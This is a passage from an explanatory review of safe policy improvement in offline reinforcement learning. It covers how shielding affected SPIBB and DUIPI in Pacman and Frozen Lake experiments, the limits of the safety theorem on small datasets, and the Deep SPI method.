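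The experiments used a θ of 0.01 in a simplified Pacman game and 0.2 elsewhere, with 1,000 runs of each. With small datasets, the shielded version of SPIBB generally did better than the original, both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. The difference was largest in Pacman, which has 117,649 states. In that game, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. Shielding also helped DUIPI, a method that penalizes actions with uncertain values.

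Much of this advantage probably comes from the operator's extra information. With little data, SPIBB mostly returns its baseline, and the shielded baseline already avoids some of the danger. In Frozen Lake, policies learned from small datasets did not reach the goal with or without the shield, but the shielded ones stayed out of the holes, while the unshielded ones took unsafe actions.

The safety guarantee probably didn't apply to these small datasets. It assumes that every state has at least one action that meets the threshold, which is unlikely when most intervals are wide. If no action does, the algorithm allows the one that comes closest, along with any that come nearly as close. This rule is sensible, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

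More data can even make the shielded baseline worse. As the intervals narrow, actions that the wide intervals had ruled out can pass the fixed threshold, and in some test problems the shielded baseline's performance fell as a result. Galesloot and colleagues chose θ to suit small datasets and had a hard time finding a value that worked for all sizes.

All these methods rely on counting visits to a limited number of states. For agents that can keep collecting data, *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) replaces counts with a limit on how much each update may change the probability of any action.
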